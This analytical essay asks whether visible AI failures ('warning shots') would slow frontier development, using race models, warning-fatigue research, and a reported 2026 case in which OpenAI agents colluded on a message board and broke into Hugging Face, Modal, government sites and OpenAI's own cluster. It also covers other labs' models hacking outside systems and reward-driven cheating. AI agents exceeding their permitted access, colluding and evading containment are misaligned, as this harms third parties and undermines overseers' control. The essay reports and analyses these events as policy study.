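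Early attempts at manipulation or escape will also tend to look amateurish. Gwern compares them to a small child's threat to kill somebody, which is funny only because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults. Nobody has such good reason to be confident about AI, yet people found the threats from Microsoft's chatbot Sydney funny and set them to music. Microsoft treated the threats as a bug, and after enough small fixes the behaviour was no longer news. Investigators of industrial accidents call a similar pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which staff ignore a fault because it caused no harm last time, and keep ignoring it until it causes harm.

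People could escape Gwern's circle by saying in advance which behaviour would change their minds, but the example in *Will there be warning shots?* is discouraging. Around 2010, people sometimes said that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The tests were artificial and the models misbehaved only some of the time, so there was always a reason to discount the result. The complaint that people shift their standards is fair, but few people made those predictions in 2010, and they weren't the ones who would have had to act.

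Even people who become alarmed may draw the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers might respond that the real danger was always bad people with AI, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a more intelligent model.

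Elmore thinks a warning shot's effectiveness depends mostly on what happens beforehand. The release of ChatGPT was a warning shot for her. She had studied language and had firm views about how hard it would be for a machine to hold a conversation, so seeing one do it overturned many of her other beliefs too. Within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. People without those views saw the same chatbot and were surprised for a day. Elmore concludes that campaigners should explain the danger and propose a response now, because how much a disaster helps their cause will be proportional to that work. She also objects on moral grounds to hoping for the disasters that campaigners are trying to prevent.

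Commenters on Elmore's essay accepted most of this but thought she understated the importance of the events themselves. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", sudden shocks that push a neglected problem onto the agenda, and one commenter suggested that a movement expecting such events should prepare differently from one expecting slow persuasion. *Will there be warning shots?* recalls that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the shock to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. This supports Elmore on the need for preparation, but it also shows that the response to a shock can have little to do with its cause.

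Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the stronger claim that a warning shot would more probably do harm than good. He thinks a good response to AI requires people to get many things right at once, and that fear corrects at most one of them. Frightened people hurry and quarrel, and the rules they write in the first weeks may be hard to change later. A backlash could also make AI researchers hostile to safety work. He gave rough estimates, which he called unstable, for a warning shot in 2023, supposing that general AI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of a good outcome. He put the chance that the warning shot would make no major difference at 85%, that it would make matters a lot worse at 12%, and that it would make them a lot better at 3%.

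Even on Bensinger's own odds, a warning shot could be worth having if a good reaction helped enough. If the chance of a good outcome is only 1%, a bad reaction can lower it by at most one percentage point, so a 12% chance of a bad reaction means an expected loss of at most 0.12 points. A 3% chance of a good reaction makes up for that if it would raise the chance of a good outcome by four points, from 1% to 5%. Bensinger's argument is stronger for people who think things are going fairly well, because they have more to lose from a bad reaction.

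Bensinger used "warning shot" to mean an event about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, and he put the chance of one ever happening at about 12%. The failures of 2026 fall well below that standard. Milder events are less likely to cause a panic, but they are also less likely to change anything.

### Scoring an agent break-in

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria that an event should meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence, and grades several imagined disasters on most of them as pass, uncertain or fail. The table applies the criteria to the Hugging Face break-in, though others could reasonably grade it differently.

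| Criterion | What it requires | Grade for the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually occurs | Pass: it happened |
| Timely | It leaves time to respond | Uncertain: nobody knows how much time remains |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fail for most people, who noticed no effect on their own lives |
| Sudden | It comes as a distinct moment, not a gradual change | Pass: it was a single, datable event |
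| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Uncertain: computer break-ins are familiar, but secret cooperation among agents was a surprise |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Pass: OpenAI said that its own agents did it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further development, not towards it | Uncertain: it could equally create demand for AI that defends computers |
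| Response availability | A workable policy is ready, with well-placed supporters | Uncertain: a developer can pause training, as happened in 2026, but a pause by one company is not a general policy |

The break-in would be easier to trace to AI than many other candidates. A pandemic designed with AI would be terrifying, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. With a break-in, the evidence is in the developer's own records, and the difficulty is making anyone outside the industry care. Past cyberattacks suggest that prolonged disruption to daily life would help more than technical sophistication. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid were more sophisticated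 but cut the power only for hours, and few people outside the security profession remember them.

A repeat of the Hugging Face episode would probably score lower. It would be just as attributable but less surprising, and if it did no more damage it would be no more visceral. It could score higher if the damage were worse, for instance if agents disabled a hospital's computers or a payment system. The standard is also demanding, and an event that fails several criteria for action against superintelligence might still persuade a company to test its agents for another two months.

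### Do people stop responding to warnings?

Evidence on warning fatigue comes mostly from other hazards, and tornadoes are among the best studied. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly large but not extreme difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Presumably fewer people took shelter in those areas, though Simmons and Sutter did not observe this directly.

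JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found a different pattern. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county predicted neither whether they would take protective action nor how common they thought false alarms were. Those who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter. This doesn't refute Simmons and Sutter, because people may describe their behavior as more sensible than it is. But together the studies suggest that false alarms cause moderate fatigue, not a general collapse of attention.

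A false tornado warning also differs from an AI failure because no tornado occurs, whereas a break-in by agents is a real event that could have been worse. Research on near misses is therefore more relevant. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, 2012) reports experiments about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

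This closely fits Gwern's argument but makes the outcome less inevitable, because the way people describe a near miss affects what they do next. The developer usually describes it first, and if it says it has fixed a configuration error, which will often be true, it encourages everyone to move on. OpenAI was unusual in calling the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". A company that says its agents got out of control and might have done much worse encourages caution, at least from other people.

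### How failures could add up

Repeated failures could also worry people more instead of tiring them. Each failure has its own explanation, but a long series suggests that the explanations are missing something. Suppose failures either come from separate faults that patches cure, with a 30% chance of another serious failure in any given year, or share a cause that patches don't touch, with an 80% chance. Someone who starts by thinking a shared cause is only 20% likely should raise that to about 40% after one year with a serious failure, 64% after two and 83% after three. These figures are invented, but they show how even a sceptic could become worried fairly quickly.

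The same three years could also reassure people. Every failure is evidence that developers can't control their systems, but every failure that people survive is also weak evidence that losing control doesn't lead to catastrophe. One person can reasonably draw both conclusions, so the public could come to distrust AI companies more each year while worrying less about extinction.

Distrust can also outlast the product that caused it. Xiao and colleagues cite research by Upol Ehsan and others showing that a withdrawn system can keep eroding trust in the institution that used it. A patch might therefore restore service without restoring the company's reputation. Lemkin went back to using Replit within days, but he told *Fortune* that he would now challenge what the agent told him, and SaaStr still doubted that people without a programmer were ready to sell software built with an agent.

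Distrust will grow only if people see the failures as related. A chatbot's threats, a deleted database and a burst of antisemitic posts don't obviously have much in common, and each company has an interest in treating its own case as special. Incident databases, journalists and courts can help people connect the failures, and a series of break-ins by agents is easier to connect than a mix of different kinds of failure. Even then, people may distrust one company rather than the technology, and that company's customers can switch to a competitor.

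## The case that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

If a failure frightens only some AI developers, the work they give up may shift to developers who worry less, leaving the total amount of AI work almost unchanged.

A hypothetical example shows how restraint by a careful developer could raise the overall failure rate. Suppose two developers each have half the market for agents. The careful one's agents fail badly in 1 task out of 10,000 and the careless one's in 5, so the average is 3. After a public accident, the careful developer spends months on safety and halves its failure rate, but it loses customers and its market share falls to 30%. The average then rises to about 3.7, even though neither developer's agents became less safe. Total use would have to fall by about 18% to keep the number of bad failures from rising.

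Honesty about failures can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Customers mostly learn about failures from the developer's own disclosures, so a company that reports its accidents can look more dangerous than one that hides them.

### Where the work can go

Work moves most easily between companies in the same country, because their products are similar and none is far ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But these shifts are also the easiest to prevent, because a single government can make the same rules for all the companies.

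American rules don't bind developers in China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone. It considers democracies' large lead in computing power their main advantage. On this view, a pause that let China catch up could do more harm than the failure that prompted it.

Work can also move from hosted models to downloadable ones. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. With a downloadable or "open-weight" model, anyone can copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it privately. The developer can't take it back, and a later fix helps only the users who install it. Moving to downloadable models reduces control the most, and it can happen without any work leaving the country, since an American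 company can run a Chinese model on American computers.

### Why a bigger disaster might not slow a race

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead.

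It seems natural that a large enough danger would override this pressure. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let *V* be the value of the system, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is aligned, *D* the harm to each player if it isn't, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the loser. Then

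leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The harm appears in both lines because a misaligned system would hurt the loser as much as the winner. A player wants to lead whenever the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. When we subtract one from the other, *D* cancels, and the condition becomes

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

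V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A player in this range deploys even though it expects a loss, because losing the race to a rival would be worse.

Suppose the winner takes everything, *I* is 10, π is 80% and *D* is 100. A player wants to lead once the system is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 37.5. If it is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so both try to lead. If a warning shot then convinces everyone that the disaster would be twice as bad, the threshold for expecting a gain rises to 62.5, but the threshold for wanting to lead stays at 12.5, so nobody becomes more willing to wait.

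A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. With winner-takes-all stakes, the advantage of leading is then

π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75% chance, it wants to lead once the system is worth 6.25. If *D* doubles, that threshold falls to zero, and the player would deploy a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. This resembles Habryka's worry that people who learn how dangerous AI is will become more eager to build it themselves.

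The same formula shows what might happen after a failure at one company. Suppose both players conclude that the company whose agents misbehaved has only a 75% chance of building an aligned system, while its rival still has 80%. With *D* at 100, the company that had the accident now waits until the system is worth 20, while its rival wants to lead once it is worth 6.25. The accident slows one developer and hurries the other, as the displacement argument predicts. But if both conclude that each company's chance is only, say, 60%, both wait until about 16.7, up from 12.5, because the prize is less certain. The effect of an accident therefore depends on whether developers treat it as one company's mistake or as evidence about the technology.

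### What the result depends on

The suicide region depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. In the example, it disappears if the loser gets 40%, because neither player then wants to lead until the system is worth 62.5, and at that point deploying is worthwhile anyway. A nearly winner-take-all outcome may be realistic for a system that gives its owner lasting military dominance, but it is a poor description of today's market for agents, in which several companies make money at once.

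The harm also has to fall equally on both sides. If the company that deploys also faces a penalty of 50 when its system proves misaligned, it waits until the system is worth 25 instead of 12.5. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. Tan accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to impose such liability or to make winners share the prize. The failures seen so far have not harmed both sides equally, since the Hugging Face break-in did little harm to OpenAI's competitors.

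The model depends most on the assumption that somebody will deploy regardless. The follower's payoff is what a player gets when its rival deploys now, and it includes the same chance of disaster. In the example, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since zero is better than −6 or −20, but that isn't an option in the model. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive. With a safe alternative like that, the 12.5 in the example would become 37.5, and it would rise further as the expected disaster grew. The model's finding that fear is useless therefore applies only to a player whose waiting protects nobody.

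### When fear makes a pause worthwhile

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and concentrate on safety. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, while one that wins after pausing always keeps control. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can, because nobody knows exactly what it takes to build superintelligence.

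A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here *s* is the country's own safety level, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and *r* is its rival's safety level. *C* is the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, and when *W* is 1 the winner takes everything.

In the table's scenario, two evenly matched countries compete for winner-takes-all stakes, with moderate uncertainty about the technology (0.2 on Roussel and colleagues' scale). If one country races while the other pauses, the one that races has a 68% chance of winning.

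| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

When the cost is below about 0.76, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Between about 0.76 and 2.2, each wants to do what the other does, so a pause can last if they trust each other. Above about 2.2, each prefers to pause even if the other races. A warning shot that raised the perceived cost from 0.5 to 1.5 wouldn't persuade either country to pause alone, but it would make an agreement to pause worth keeping.

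The two models share some assumptions but reach different conclusions. In both, a disaster hurts both sides equally, and the table assumes that the winner takes everything, as Tan's example does. They differ on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys at once and runs the same risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one country's pause cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 10% even if the other keeps racing, because the careful country may still win.

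Which model fits better probably depends on how close developers are to general AI. With years to go, a careful developer that waits may still get there first, or may publish safety methods that its rivals adopt. If a careless rival is only a few weeks away, waiting protects nobody. Larsen and colleagues argued that time gained just before general AI arrives is the most valuable, and the two models together suggest that it may also be the hardest to gain.

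Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation very like displacement, in which one country would win 73% of the time if both behaved alike. That country prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from losing control passes about 0.7. The country that is behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 1.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and its chance of winning falls to 56%. It accepts this because it fears a disaster more than losing ground.

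Their model assumes that a winner who paused runs no risk at all, which favours pausing. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. None of this evidence shows how governments weigh the danger against the benefits of winning, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

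### How far behind the followers are

How risky a pause is depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a common view that downloadable models from any country were three to six months behind the closed models that attacked Hugging Face.

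The gap may be shortest in cybersecurity, where that is most worrying. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese downloadable models. They described a new one from Zhipu that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that one can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, so it matters more that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the chairmen, strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

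If every leading American developer stopped for six weeks and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the pause would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If only Anthropic paused, the American lead wouldn't shrink, provided another American company was level with Anthropic.

However, Chinese developers might also slow down if American developers did. The chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models' abilities, using answers collected through fraudulent accounts. If that is right, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. The American lead would shrink, but the frontier would also advance more slowly, which is the purpose of a pause. The chairmen were making a case against Chinese AI, so they had some reason to emphasise copying over original work.

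### Who is adopting Chinese models, and why

Some American companies already rely heavily on Chinese downloadable models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One is in an assistant that helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. The lawmakers also cited Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

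Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so figures for AI spending can miss this use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, offers other evidence of its scale. By March 2026, people had used Hugging Face to publish more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. The paper describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

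The committees found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, so their adoption isn't evidence that American caution drove customers away. Much of the adoption also came before the break-ins. Luong's count dates from March, and the committees began investigating in April, three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the adoption does show that companies have an alternative and will use it. If American developers withdrew products or raised prices after an accident, many customers would know they could switch to Chinese models.

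Chinese open-weight models may become less attractive. The committees say that the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. China's government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But such a restriction wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded. The committees warn that removing entrenched Chinese models could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

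The Hugging Face break-in gave downloadable models some good publicity. A Chinese model called GLM 5.2 helped contain the attack, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open AI tools for defending computers. As Perrigo reports, many of them also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban downloadable models. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and later OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. So a failure of closed models partly strengthened the case for models that developers cannot withdraw after release. Supporters reasonably argue that defenders need tools they can run and adapt themselves, but attackers can use the same tools.

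### What competitors did in 2026

When OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, its closest rival, Anthropic, also paused some training, for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This contradicts the simplest form of the displacement argument, which predicts that competitors would hurry to take advantage of OpenAI's pause. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the AI companies had made no formal agreement.

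This is encouraging but limited evidence. Anthropic paused after incidents involving its own models, so it may have been responding to those rather than to OpenAI's example. By early September, only these two leading developers had disclosed pauses. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the petition to slow AI, but this required nothing of their employers. Zhipu's cyber-capable model was already circulating that month, so restraint at two American companies evidently didn't stop powerful models from spreading.

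Customers don't seem to have left OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Investors didn't react badly to a later delay by Anthropic either. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

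But neither company withdrew its products while it paused training, so customers had no reason to leave, and they would barely notice if a future model came a few weeks late. A year-long pause would test the argument properly, because customers would then see a rival's clearly better model.

Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look most careful about safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for something more capable. That suggests voluntary restraint can last only so long, perhaps a few weeks or months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, evidently saw this problem, since he raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui thought such an agreement might be hard to reach.

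### If American funding collapsed

American AI companies could also be displaced if they lost funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) describes how China might benefit if investors lost faith in them. The American companies would cut staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts, where money is more reliable. Chinese developers get funding from the state as well as private investors, and they concentrate on cheap, practical models, so they could take over markets the American companies had abandoned, especially in poorer countries. Each layer of Chinese technology a country adopted would make switching back harder.

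Part of this argument assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, but their rapid progress in 2026 contradicts that. The part about funding doesn't depend on a plateau, since lawsuits or regulation after a serious accident could also scare off investors.

Still, Chatham House's argument is mostly about market share. A Chinese company that sells cheap models to hospitals and phone companies abroad isn't necessarily closer to superintelligence. Frontier training needs enormous computing power, in which the United States and its allies have a large lead. An American crash could therefore both delay the frontier and increase China's influence. That might be acceptable to someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI, but not to someone who worries mainly about Chinese power.

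### Failures on both sides

Careless developers have accidents too. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their agents' behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, sometimes by cheating. Competitors that train agents in a similar way should expect similar trouble, and more of it if they spend less on safety. If customers and governments hear about those accidents, carelessness will become less of an advantage.

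*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into a recommendation. It says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. In terms of Tan's model, Amodei is asking developers to lower their estimate of everyone's safety, not just OpenAI's, which is the response that slows both sides.

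In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also says he thinks careful companies can make others more careful. When new employees joined because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Caution could plausibly spread this way, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but this is one executive's account of his own company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too.

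Fear may spread across borders less easily. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker hacked several of South Korea's largest financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The attack was frightening, but a person directed it, so people could easily blame the criminal instead of the AI. And because the model was downloadable, no company could have responded by switching it off.

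Governments can share information about accidents even while they compete, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. People who want to slow down disagree about what else to do about China. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He prefers slower development at home, talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined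 to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Lifland's plan depends on China's leaders seeing a pause as a sign of genuine fear rather than as an opportunity. The two race models suggest that they gain by pausing too if they think that losing control of AI would be very harmful and that an American pause makes it less likely. But if they think that someone will build the system anyway, they gain by using the time to catch up.

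Each side would also need to check what the other was doing. Tan argues that reliable inspection would calm a race while both sides were far from the finish, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind would know it had time to be careful. Near the end, inspection could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system first unless it could count on a share of the prize.

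## How developers and governments responded to the agent break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began during OpenAI's test of how well its own models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was a research model it never intended to release. The failure occurred in internal use, and outsiders heard about it because the agents reached another company. The months from July to December 2026 are the nearest thing so far to a test of whether visible failures can slow deployment enough to buy time for alignment. The failure was serious, public and plainly the work of AI, and two leading developers stopped some of their training afterwards.

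### What the agents reached and who noticed

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They were attempting 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Agents stuck on those exercises began sharing notes on an improvised message board and looking for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. They had already got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

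OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the outside organisations, the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some refused, including one that reasoned that the others were "clearly unethical" and left. The agents that joined gained nothing, because they were trying to satisfy a check that wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test.

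Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, contained it, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July prompted an investigation, and investigators linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

But almost two months earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later handled the problem didn't grasp what this meant. In early July, agents overloaded a shared service until it crashed. Security staff closed the holes they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

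While the misbehaviour stayed within OpenAI, staff fixed the particular faults and carried on, a small-scale example of patch-and-ship. Once it reached another company, OpenAI stopped whole categories of work. This contrast is only weak evidence that visibility matters, because the later events were also much more serious.

Other developers soon had incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. UK government testers reported a separate case involving Claude Mythos 5. In August, Meta confirmed that one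 of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, 2026). In September, The Indian Express (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Most of OpenAI's later disclosures concerned what its agents had done before 20 July. By late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). In some, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what their users asked. The research firm Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*,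 published by KQED). OpenAI hadn't confirmed that attempt. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

So the public received the news in instalments over three months. That might have tired people, but it also made it hard to treat the Hugging Face break-in as a single odd event.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves.

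The signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The list of signers was impressive mainly for its prominent names, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a count from the day of publication of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4% of the three companies' staff. Nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only about 2% of Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

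It is hard to say how much of this was due to the break-in. Nolan wrote in a later article that the incidents prompted the letter, but the letter doesn't mention them, and the concern it states is that AI research will accelerate beyond human control. Anthropic connected its endorsement to research it had published on that subject in June. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits the letter to two advocacy organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The organisers had probably started earlier, because a week is very little time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,200 names at rival companies. The break-in probably brought them more signatures.

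Nate Soares thought the letter was decent by 2024 standards but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. He objected that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break into other companies, when many signers feared human extinction. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures.

Mowshowitz's position moved further than the letter's. Before the break-in, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down just for the sake of it. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt until it had solved some severe alignment problems. A warning shot should have this effect, but he had been writing about AI risk for years. As Elmore would predict, the break-in had the most effect on someone who already had an explanation for it.

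### What the developers stopped

OpenAI acted before the letter appeared. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide what could safely resume.

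The best-known measure was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn dates the pause to late July. OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI announced no pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

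In the same announcement, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company was using smaller runs to check how its models behaved, and wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. This hold was separate from the two-week pause and potentially much more important.

A third measure was to slow the development of a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI announced this on 7 August, saying the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

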